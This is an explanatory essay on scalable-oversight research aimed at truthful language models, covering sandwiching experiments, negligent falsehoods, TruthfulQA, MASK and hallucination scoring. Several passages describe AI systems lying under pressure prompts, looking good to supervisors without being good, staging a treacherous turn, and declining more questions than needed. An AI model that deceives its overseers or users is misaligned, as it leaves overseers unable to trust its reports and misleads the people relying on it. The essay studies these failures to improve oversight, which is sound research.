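# Objections to scalable-oversight research on truthful language models, and the replies

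## What is this research, and what is it for?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI models on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Since 2021, some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed developing such methods by practising on the problem of getting existing language models to answer truthfully. They hope the experience will carry over to later systems that know more than anyone does.

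Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained the idea in 2021 with an example about health advice. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, had been trained on a great deal of writing about symptoms and illnesses. Cotra thought it could probably advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But when a person typed in their symptoms, GPT-3 continued the text as a random internet user might, instead of giving its best advice. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get it to give the best advice it can. She also asked how they could tell when they had succeeded, which may well be the harder question.

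Cotra calls GPT-3 in this role a narrowly superhuman model, meaning one with the potential to outdo a given group of people at a particular task. The group in her example is Reddit users, not doctors, so the standard is lower than the name suggests. One reader, Abram Demski, objected that GPT-3 is superhuman by this definition at nearly everything people write about, so "narrowly" is the wrong word. Cotra agreed that the label was awkward and replied that she meant using some people to align a model in a domain where the model is better than those people.

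Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, for which nobody can write down a formula that scores the result. People have to score these tasks, and they make mistakes. Superhuman skill alone therefore does not make a model good to practise on. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go better than any human, but the rules of Go determine who has won, so its trainers never needed anyone's opinion of its moves.

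### How a model learns, and where the raters come in

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text convincingly.

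Pretraining rewards the likely continuation of a text, whether or not it is true. The likely continuation of a forum question is the sort of answer that forum users write. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of asking a model what happens if you break a mirror. A less advanced model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The superstition may be the better prediction of what people write. More pretraining can therefore make a model more knowledgeable but also, on some questions, more often wrong.

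To get something other than imitation, developers add learning from human feedback: they train the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries, and then went through a cycle of three steps, which developers can repeat as often as they like:

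1. They collected several summaries of each post, some from the current model, some from its earlier version and some from the original human writers, and showed them in pairs to human raters, who picked the better one.
2. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices.
3. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and score, to shift the summarising model towards summaries that the reward model scored highly.

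If the reward model gives two summaries of the same post scores of r(A) and r(B), then r(A) − r(B) is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer A. A difference of zero means an even chance, and a difference of about 1.1 means odds of three to one in A's favor. The score therefore measures how likely raters are to prefer a summary, and accuracy affects it only to the extent that raters notice and care.

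Errors can come from the raters or from the reward model, which only approximates their ratings. By Cotra's account, when Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries became repetitive and even offensive. The researchers responded with a penalty that grew as the summarising model strayed from the human-written summaries. This penalty helps with errors in the approximation but not with errors in the ratings, which are the ones that matter for scalable oversight.

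Someone judging a summary of a Reddit post can read the post, but someone with no medical training who compares two diagnoses has nothing comparable to read and will tend to choose the one that sounds right. The reward model then learns what sounds right, and the training optimises for it. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Owain Evans wrote that the behaviour of advanced systems may have consequences that people find too difficult or too slow to evaluate, in which case plain human feedback no longer supplies a good training signal. He also suggested that a milder version of the problem could already affect current models, as a drift towards falsehoods that most people approve of, such as popular misconceptions and comforting lies. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on Cotra's proposal, thought the most likely failure by far was a system that looks good to its supervisors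 without being good.

### Truthful, honest, and negligently false

Someone who wants "true answers" from a model might want it to be truthful or to be honest. Evans calls a model truthful to the degree that it avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes, and honest if it asserts only what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

A model can be honest without being truthful, and vice versa. For example, a model that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so. If it instead says that the Earth is round because that answer does better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest. This second case is harder for anyone who wants to rely on tests, because a model that believes the Earth is round would give the same answer, and no quiz on the shape of the Earth will distinguish the two.

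Checking a model's truthfulness means comparing its statements with the world, while checking its honesty means comparing them with its beliefs, and it is not obvious what those are. Evans gives an example in which GPT-3 correctly predicts that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson would answer "no". He leaves open, as a problem for research, whether GPT-3 then knows that the answer is yes.

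A truthful model can still be vague, admit to being unsure or decline to answer. Under a strict definition, a model that refuses every question is perfectly truthful, which is why Evans also wants models to be knowledgeable and candid. He suggests that a model might still count as truthful if it repeats a mistaken expert consensus, since the best human experts also say false things.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, sets a narrower standard in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He singles out negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have known this. Suppose a model gives the wrong date for an obscure battle. If no source available to it has the right date and it has no reason to doubt its answer, the statement is false but hardly negligent. A model is negligent if it tells a user that breaking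 a mirror brings seven years of bad luck when it can explain where that superstition comes from.

Hilton makes this restriction because a negligent falsehood is a clear failure of alignment. People want the model to avoid it, and the model should be able to, but it fails. An ordinary falsehood may show only that the model lacks the knowledge. Whether this distinction between alignment and capability holds up is disputed. Hilton admits that it is usually easier to tell whether a statement is false than whether a system could feasibly have known that it was. In practice, he would settle for work on plausibly negligent falsehoods and let some of the effort go into capabilities that improve truthfulness.

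### Sandwiching

Suppose a new training method makes a model's health advice look much better to people who know little medicine. The method may have worked, or the model may have become better at impressing them. To tell these apart, Cotra proposes an experiment she calls sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less expert group, with help but no expert input, tries to get expert-level results from the model. The experts show what the model could have done under good supervision.

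In one of her examples, researchers first fine-tune a coding model with demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers, and measure how well it writes short functions. Then they try to match that performance using a process that people who can't program can carry out. In another, the model translates between English and French, and its supervisors are fluent in one of the languages and have only a dictionary for the other.

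Cotra lists several ways to help the less expert supervisors, and expects the answer to be some combination of them. Other models can explain technical terms to the supervisors, or find and summarise the relevant papers. The researchers can split a problem into parts and divide these among many people. The model can explain its own answers in simpler terms. Better training for the supervisors, and better ways of telling their good judgements from their mistakes, may also help somewhat. Another candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less knowledgeable judge.

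The design depends on keeping expertise out. Wentworth argued that experts, and any data that came from them, must be completely absent from the training process being tested, and Cotra endorsed this. Her own description also rules out procedures that rely on the researchers' understanding of the particular subject. The rules are this strict because the methods are meant for a future in which a model outperforms everyone at the task, when there will be no experts to rely on.

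A single fraction expresses how far a method has got:

share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) / (expert score − unaided score)

Suppose the less expert group scores 50 without help and 70 with it, and the experts score 90. The share of the gap closed by the help is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 20/40, or one half.

A high share of the gap closed may reflect weak experts as much as good help. If the experts had scored 75 instead of 90, the same 20-point gain would have closed four fifths of the gap instead of half. If the help misleads people, the share is negative. If experts and unassisted non-experts score nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and small measurement errors change the result greatly. The share also leaves out what the model scores by itself. If the model alone scores 70 and the assisted group copies its answers, the share is still one half, even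 though nobody has supervised the model.

### What the practice is supposed to achieve

Cotra's general argument comes from engineering, where people get good at things by building prototypes and improving them. She wants researchers to encounter the serious problems of alignment early, while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and there is time to study what went wrong. One of these problems is the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well while people train and watch it, then acts against them once it can. She also gives three more specific ways the work could lower the risk from advanced AI.

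The most modest purpose of this research is to build know-how. Cotra thinks any successful approach to alignment will probably draw on human demonstrations or feedback and use machine-learning tools to go beyond raw human judgement. If so, much will depend on practical details such as who does the judging, how much practice they get, how researchers word the questions and combine the answers, and whether there is decent software for collecting feedback. Researchers can learn these things with current models.

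Cotra also thinks this research could produce better assistants before superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. If developers make each generation of models as helpful as it can be on fuzzy tasks, people will enter the next stage with better forecasts, better policy advice and better help with research, including alignment research. She adds that it is comparatively easy to get an AI system to pursue clicks or money, because anyone can count them. This gives people who pursue countable things an advantage over people who pursue, say, scientific understanding, and progress on fuzzy tasks would narrow that advantage.

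The most ambitious route is to find or test a method that would keep working however capable the models become. Experimenters could test theorists' proposals, such as iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person helped by several copies of a model trains a stronger model, whose copies then help in the next round. Experiments could also produce a solution directly. Much theoretical work aims for a method that would succeed even if models always generalised from their training in the worst possible way. Cotra suspects that no such method may exist, but that there may still be one that works for the way models actually generalise.

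She guesses that this last route accounts for between a third and three quarters of the total value. If she is right, someone who shows that practice on current models will never yield a lasting solution has removed that share of the case for the research. They would still have to address the know-how and the better assistants separately.

Evans describes a more direct use for honest or truthful models. An AI system might propose a plan too complicated for its overseers to evaluate. If they could rely on the system to report accurately what it expected the plan to lead to, they could use that report in the training reward to discourage plans with bad consequences they would have missed. The overseers would then have to make sure the reports are honest instead of evaluating the plans themselves. Evans also hopes for benefits to society well before that stage, including better public knowledge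 and easier cooperation between organisations that do not trust each other.

Cotra leaves the choice of task open, while Hilton proposes truthful language models as a "warm-up" for aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). He means a research goal that people could plausibly reach in a few years, that leads naturally to projects useful for alignment, and that has a similar structure to the final problem. He sees several similarities between the two problems. Like an aligned AGI, a truthful model has to be competitive with other models of its time, fail rarely, and keep behaving well when it moves from training to use. Simple human approval will probably help make a model truthful, but it will not be enough.

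Hilton calls an approach output-driven when researchers choose projects to reach a useful end result, and method-driven when they choose them to test a particular technique. Sandwiching experiments are mostly method-driven. Hilton is inclined to stay slightly on the method-driven side while keeping a definite product in mind. The product is an assistant that works purely through text and attempts any reasonable task with no side effects in the world. It would hedge claims that might not be true, without hedging everything. In ordinary use, 99.9% of its unhedged claims would be free of negligent falsehood. To test it against hostile use, 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to get a negligent falsehood out of it within ten exchanges.

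Hilton calls the numbers indicative. An assistant that makes 20 unhedged claims in a typical answer and just meets the 99.9% target would produce one negligent falsehood in every 50 answers on average. That would be good for an encyclopaedia, but it is far short of what Hilton says aligned AGI requires, because there even one sufficiently bad failure is too many. He expected that building the assistant would take a lot of work but no fundamental new insight. He thought it would be enough to combine future pretrained models, the methods of an OpenAI system called WebGPT, some form of debate, and adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model fail and training it on them).

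### Two early systems

When Cotra wrote, she knew of no project that did everything she was asking for. The closest was the work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, from Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI. By her account, the trained model wrote better summaries than the Reddit users who had supplied the examples. It surpassed the people who judged it only in a modest sense. The researchers trained these raters, gave them feedback, framed the questions in easier ways and combined the votes well, which got more out of the ratings than a naive setup would have. Cotra thought the method was general enough to work on considerably harder tasks, though the paper contains no argument for this. She proposed sandwiching as the next step.

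WebGPT followed in 2021. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 with human feedback to answer questions with the help of web searches, and the model gave references for what it wrote. Hilton, who presents WebGPT as an early attempt at a truthful language model, values the references because they improved the evaluation of factual accuracy. It is easy to see why they would. A rater who does not know whether a claim is true may still be able to tell whether the page cited for it supports it. That lightens the rater's job without completing it, since the page may itself be wrong. Hilton saw signs, even so, that optimising for human judgements was breaking down with WebGPT, and wrote that more sophisticated techniques were starting to look attractive. (The model's access to the web brought a safety worry with it.)

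Some of the sharpest critics of the wider programme approved of the summarisation work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, commented at length on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky said that if an equally good project lacked funding, he would write to other funders or possibly have his institute pay for it. He and Hubinger questioned how much such projects can teach about the harder problem, and whether a call for useful models would attract the right projects. Other objections came from readers of Hilton's post and of *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper in which Evans and others proposed public standards of truthfulness for AI systems. Cotra and Hilton also raised several objections to their own work.

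| Objection | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Making a model truthful or more useful is largely a matter of making it more capable | Yudkowsky, about sandwiching; Hilton, about his own proposal |
| The work is too narrow, or too close to product engineering, to bear on alignment | Hubinger; Hilton, about his own proposal |
| Companies would do it anyway, and it may speed up AI development | Cotra and Hilton, about their own proposals |
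| Letting models use the internet is dangerous | Hilton, about work in the style of WebGPT |
| Somebody has to decide what counts as true | Readers of *Truthful AI*, with political fact-checkers in mind |
| People cannot judge answers that they could not have produced | Wentworth; Evans, about future models |
| It does not help against a model that deceives on purpose | Cotra, about her own proposal |
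| Methods that work on current models may fail on far more capable ones | Yudkowsky; a reader of Hilton's post |

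## Is making a model truthful anything more than making it more capable?

A model that knows more will usually say fewer false things. Critics conclude that research on truthful models is capabilities research, meaning work that mainly makes AI systems able to do more, and that it has no special claim on safety funding. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) put the argument bluntly in *Safetywashing*, writing that truthfulness is a synonym for accuracy, which is already the main thing AI researchers measure and try to improve. They list this among "dubious intuitive arguments", alongside arguments for the other side, because they think only measurement can settle the matter. Their own measurements supported much of the argument.

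They also make a version of this argument about scalable oversight. Once models outperform the people who rate them, developers need a better source of feedback just to keep improving their products. Anyone who invents one removes an obstacle to more capable AI, whatever their intentions.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Some researchers who worry about AI risk grant most of this and aim for honesty instead. They regard truthfulness as a mixture of accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence. Making a model more accurate means giving it more knowledge or better reasoning, which helps it with nearly everything. But a model can become more honest without learning any new facts, if it stops saying things that contradict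 its beliefs.

This narrower target leaves out some things safety researchers want. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, somebody has to check each side's claims. A model that is better at checking them would help people supervise other models, even if it is also just a more capable model. A proponent can therefore accept that truthfulness overlaps with capability and still think some of the overlapping work is worth doing.

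Hilton keeps truthfulness as the target but counts only negligent falsehoods, the ones that an AI system could feasibly have known to be false. This separates failures of alignment from ignorance. As he notes in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, it also means a developer can sensibly aim for a tiny rate of negligent falsehoods, even when users are trying to trick the model. That aim would make no sense for falsehoods in general, because anyone can trip a model up by asking about things just beyond its knowledge.

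### A worked example

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions without declining any. The small model holds the right answer to 60 of them and states it 54 times. The large model holds the right answer to 85 and states it 68 times. For simplicity, assume every other answer is false.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers it holds | 60 | 85 |
| Right answers it states | 54 | 68 |
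| Share of the held answers that it states | 90% | 80% |
| False answers where it held the right one | 6 | 17 |
| False answers where it did not | 40 | 15 |
| All false answers | 46 | 32 |

On an ordinary test the large model looks more truthful because it gives 14 more true answers, but that gain comes entirely from knowledge. The large model is less candid about what it knows. Its avoidable falsehoods have nearly tripled, from 6 to 17, and make up more than half of its false answers, compared with about one in eight for the small model. A critic who looks at the total and a proponent who looks at the avoidable falsehoods will both have correct numbers but disagree about whether truthfulness has improved.

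If each model says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the right answer, the small model's false answers fall from 46 to 6 and the large model's from 32 to 17. The small model now gives far fewer false answers than the large one, though neither has learned anything. Abstaining in this way requires calibration, because a model has to recognise which answers it lacks. The remaining false answers occur when a model has the right answer but doesn't give it, which is a failure of honesty, or at least a failure to use what it has.

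In practice, nobody can look up which answers a model holds. Research on this question has largely relied on tests that recorded the true answers and left researchers to guess which answers the model held.

### TruthfulQA, and what became of its finding on size

The first well-known test of truthfulness seemed to refute the objection. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two reasons why a language model might say something false. It may have learned too little from its training text. For example, when they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643. Or it may have learned the text well and repeat a falsehood that people often write, which they called an imitative falsehood. A larger model should make fewer arithmetic errors but repeat more imitative falsehoods.

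TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, designed to draw out imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that models learn from human text. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest, with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Across all the questions, the best model was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

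If truthfulness had kept declining as models became more capable, critics could not have called it "just capability". The scoring made the decline look starker than it was, because Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as a truthful answer and measured informativeness separately. A small model could therefore score well without saying anything useful, while larger models were more informative. The best model gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

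TruthfulQA tested its first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3, dropped those the model consistently got right, and kept 437. It then added 380 questions without testing them. This selection biases the results against the largest GPT-3, but it does not explain why larger models were also less truthful in the other model families. The wording of the questions does not explain the trend either, because larger models did better on plain trivia questions with the same syntax.

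By 2024 the trend had reversed. Ren and colleagues ranked 26 chat models by general ability and by score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which a model picks from ready-made answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 81.2%. The correlation was still 69.7% among base models, which have had only pretraining, so the training that discourages falsehoods in chat models probably doesn't fully explain the change.

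*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) tries to explain the change. Across 63 base models from 16 families, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among models below about 3.5 billion parameters, and the two rose together above that size. They also rose together across 34 frontier models from ten laboratories, with a correlation of +0.72. The estimate of the turning point is imprecise, ranging from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and depends on training data and model design. With carefully selected data, a one-billion-parameter model behaved like one ten times larger that had trained on ordinary web text. The paper is a single-author preprint. Size alone also cannot be the explanation, because the largest GPT-3 was far above the proposed threshold when it did so badly in 2021, but the finding for frontier models still favours the critics.

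Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asked how much extra training it takes to reduce a model's false answers to a fixed level. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing required varied as N^−0.05, where N is the model's size. By that formula, a model 144 times larger needs about a fifth less computing to correct. Larger models still needed correcting, but this took no more computing than for smaller ones. The result weakened considerably when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error, which suggests that larger models took no more computing partly because they started with fewer errors. The effort also rose more steeply among the largest models. This too is a single-author preprint, with a simple test in which models choose between two answers, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier systems.

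### How closely the tests follow general ability

Ren and colleagues ranked models by ability using their scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They found the single direction along which the models differed most and used each model's position along it as its capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each supposed test of safety, where 100% means the order is identical and −100% means it is reversed.

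For comparison, American students' math scores on two college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ability tests for chat models have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety test that correlates this strongly with ability therefore measures little that an ability test would not.

| Test, scored so that higher is safer | What it involves | Correlation with capabilities score |
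|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY in experiments on scalable oversight, and Ren and colleagues conclude that much of this research repackages general improvements in capability. Their evidence does not quite support that conclusion, because they compared different models on the same questions, whereas a sandwiching experiment compares what people get out of one model with and without help. The high correlation for GPQA shows that more capable models answer more science questions correctly, but it does not show whether a given kind of help lets a non-expert notice a wrong answer. The criticism fully applies if a laboratory trains a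 model to answer more GPQA questions correctly and presents the score as progress in oversight.

Ren and colleagues reply that researchers can agree to hold the model fixed when they compare safety methods, but they doubt that such agreements last once a test becomes popular. They cite work on image recognition under distortion, where researchers proposed measures that controlled for ability, but later papers gradually stopped using them. They prefer tests designed to be independent of ability. They also argue that if a more capable model will acquire some desirable property anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain. This argument is better than the claim that truthfulness and accuracy are synonyms, because it still applies if the two are different but improve together.

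How strongly calibration correlates with capability depends on how calibration is measured. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test was 95.5%. Another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its success rate, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

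A little algebra explains the difference. If a model is always c confident and right a fraction p of the time, then

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score measures miscalibration, while the second is small whenever the model is nearly always right. Suppose model A is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and model B is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. B is overconfident but scores 0.0081 + 0.09 = 0.0981, and lower scores are better. A laboratory that used the Brier score to compare the models' calibration would therefore favor B for being right more often, even though A is better calibrated.

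### Separating honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that compares what a model says with what it believes. Some of them had also worked on *Safetywashing*. The test has 1,500 items, 500 of which they keep private so that they can detect developers training on the rest. Each item concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and the researchers take it through three steps:

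1. They give the model a "pressure prompt", which puts it in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide.
2. They ask the same model about the fact neutrally, three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model works out which answer each response amounts to. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy.

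Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%), as in the worked example. Among well-known models, the share of items on which they lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

The negative correlation is probably overstated. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the headline score counts it as having no belief and therefore as not lying. Small models are inconsistent more often. Suppose a small model holds steady beliefs on 50 of 100 items and a large one on 90, and both contradict their beliefs 30% of the time. The small model lies 15 times and the large one 27 times, so their honesty scores are 85% and 73%, even though they are equally inclined to lie.

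In many of the MASK items, a model that lies is also following its user's instructions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure prompt, which include requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods, to invent statistics and to write disinformation. Evans had called falsehoods that a model produces on request "obedient" and suggested testing for them separately. A model that follows instructions better may well produce more of them. MASK is therefore better evidence of whether a model refuses to lie for its user than of whether it would lie for reasons of its own.

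Neither difficulty supports the claim that honesty is just capability. Even if the true correlation were zero, more training would still not make models more honest. The measurement is also reasonably sound. Hand labels for answers to 150 items agreed with the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

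More tellingly, honesty improved without any change to what the models knew. Starting the prompt with a short instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 8.8% for one with 13 billion. Training small additions to the models, to push their internal activity towards the pattern it shows when they are told to be honest, raised honesty by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively. Both models were old and small by 2025, and both still lied fairly often. Ability may still contribute. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) links honesty to reasoning before answering, and developers are already improving reasoning for their own purposes.

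### Why models guess when they could abstain

The worked example also had the models decline questions that they could not answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models so seldom do. They start with pretraining, and with a model that has seen only true statements. Such a model can also serve as a judge of new statements: anything to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid. If you then test this judge on a list that is half true statements and half random errors, its mistakes set a lower limit on the falsehoods that the model produces:

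rate of false output ≥ about 2 × (rate of misjudged statements)

The relation holds for a calibrated model when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. A stranger's birthday is such a case, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the training text does not contain the date, nothing distinguishes the right one, so the judge can only guess. It then misjudges half the statements, and the lower limit on false output is close to 100%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a related limit, which Kalai and colleagues extend to models that can decline to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

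More training text would shrink this problem, which partly supports the critics. But the limit applies to a model that imitates its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only with a calculator and a table of known answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could move a language model towards that behaviour.

They blame the way people score models for the fact that it mostly hasn't. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under this rule, someone with no idea of a person's birthday should still name a date, since one chance in 365 of a point is better than none. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is training it to guess. Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it has to be, and to set the penalty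 for mistakes accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a required confidence of 50% the penalty is 1 point. For 75% it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and for 90% it is 9.

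OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a real case from SimpleQA. This test sorts answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*).

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, wrong answers costing 0 | 24 | 22 |
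| Points per 100 questions, wrong answers costing 1 | −51 | −4 |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave slightly fewer right answers than o4-mini and about a third as many wrong ones. It ranks behind o4-mini on accuracy but far ahead under the one-point penalty. Nobody had told either model about a penalty, so this comparison shows the effect of the scoring rule, not how the models would behave under it. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat them both, so even gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed too often for a rule under which a model should answer only when it is at least 50% confident.

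Knowing when to decline might itself be a capability. Among older models, OpenAI found that those designed to spend longer reasoning declined more often, and suggested that reasoning may help them recognise what they do not know. In its later post, OpenAI argues that a model needs only modest ability to know when to decline, and that having less ability can even make this easier. A small model that can't read Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that can read some must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Both points can be true, since reasoning may be only one of the things that help a model recognise its ignorance.

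More recent comparisons also show that models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how much they make up. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.80% of the people, places and things in the test. Llama made things up for 30.00% of the total and Gemma for 58.67%, because Llama declined more often. But models can also decline too often. In the same test, GPT-5-Mini declined about half the questions.

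*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. Models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The gap suggests that models often describe something they would have called non-existent if asked, and it is as close as any of these tests comes to a count of negligent falsehoods. But the models that most often declined to describe imaginary concepts were also relatively likely to decline real ones, so some of their apparent caution was general reticence rather than calibration.

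Programmers who use AI meet the same problem when a model invents software packages, the ready-made components that a program loads. Five models tested in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a comparable 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. Two of the five are small, cheap models, so the comparison isn't a clean test of how much the best models improved in two years. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that falsehoods simply go away as models improve. The ranking also depended on the measure used. GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate per package mentioned but the best per response, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests.

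### What the objection defeats

The objection holds for any measure that counts right answers and compares one model with another. These measures include TruthfulQA in its multiple-choice form, GPQA, and the Brier score when people use it to rank models. A higher score is good for users, but a developer who offers it as evidence of safety has mostly shown that the model is more capable. Simple counts of false statements are not much better, because they fall both when a model learns more and when it refuses to answer.

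The objection that truthfulness is only capability fails when the measure takes the model's knowledge into account. A model can contradict its own neutral answers less often, match its confidence more closely to its success rate, and give fewer wrong answers for the same number of right ones, all without knowing any more than before. For honesty, the limited evidence suggests that greater capability alone does not bring this improvement.

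In principle, negligent falsehoods belong with these measures. The weakness of Hilton's original proposal was that someone had to judge what a system could feasibly have known. Asking the model the same question in a neutral prompt, as MASK does, gives a usable estimate of this for facts that people can check. A project on truthful models can answer the critics by publishing that estimate before and after training, along with how many questions the model answers correctly and how many it declines.

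## Is the research too narrow, or too practical, to bear on alignment?

Even a project that makes a model more honest without making it more capable can teach researchers little about alignment. Hubinger raised this worry about the draft of Cotra's proposal. He wrote that building something useful takes a lot of engineering unrelated to alignment, and he expected most of the effort to go into that. A team that wanted GPT-3 to give good medical advice would have to work out many details specific to medicine, and might afterwards know little more about aligning models.

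Hubinger wanted researchers to work directly on getting models to tell people everything they know, which is closely related to a property Christiano calls ascription universality. He thought direct work would also give faster feedback, because researchers who study truthful answers in general can try one technique after another without having to keep adjusting a model for medicine to deliver the working medical adviser they promised.

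### Useful models or honest ones

Cotra had written that a project probably didn't count as the research she meant unless it made the model useful. She explained to Hubinger that usefulness was only a check on whether the researchers had picked a hard enough problem. If a task was neither valuable nor interesting, she suspected that aligning a model to it was too easy to be good practice. She agreed that polishing the result into a product would waste time.

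Her example was the work on summaries. A company selling a summarising tool would have collected demonstrations from expert writers and hard-coded some rules, but the researchers did neither. Their model was still much more useful than plain GPT-3, because it had been trained to help instead of to continue the text. Hubinger said this was a good example of what he wanted too. He compared it with research on Go, where researchers learn about AI if they use general methods but mostly about Go if they build in a lot of knowledge of the game.

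By this point Hubinger and Cotra agreed on what a good project looked like, but disagreed about how to describe the research to newcomers. Hubinger preferred a slogan like "get language models to answer questions honestly". Cotra replied that this would leave out worthwhile projects, such as helping people who can't program to train a coding model, or getting GPT-3 to write a good mystery story with feedback from people who write badly. She also thought the word "honesty" would invite dull work on errors that people can already notice. A researcher could spend years on such errors without having to supervise a model that knew more than they did.

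Hubinger said he had not considered this and that it made him more convinced by her proposal. He ended by calling her version a good pitch to try, though he still expected it to produce a lot of useless product engineering.

The truthfulness tests described earlier suggest that Cotra was right about where the honesty slogan would lead. People with internet access easily beat the best model of 2021 on TruthfulQA. The MASK items concern facts that anyone can look up, and grading SimpleQA answers as right or wrong depends on already knowing the right ones.

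But Hubinger was right about the speed of direct work, because the MASK researchers could try remedies for dishonesty without building a product first. Their method may also work in the situation Cotra cared about, where overseers can't answer the questions themselves. It compares a model's statements with the model's own answers to neutral prompts, so nobody needs to know the truth. It would catch a model that contradicts itself, but not one that gives the same false answer both times.

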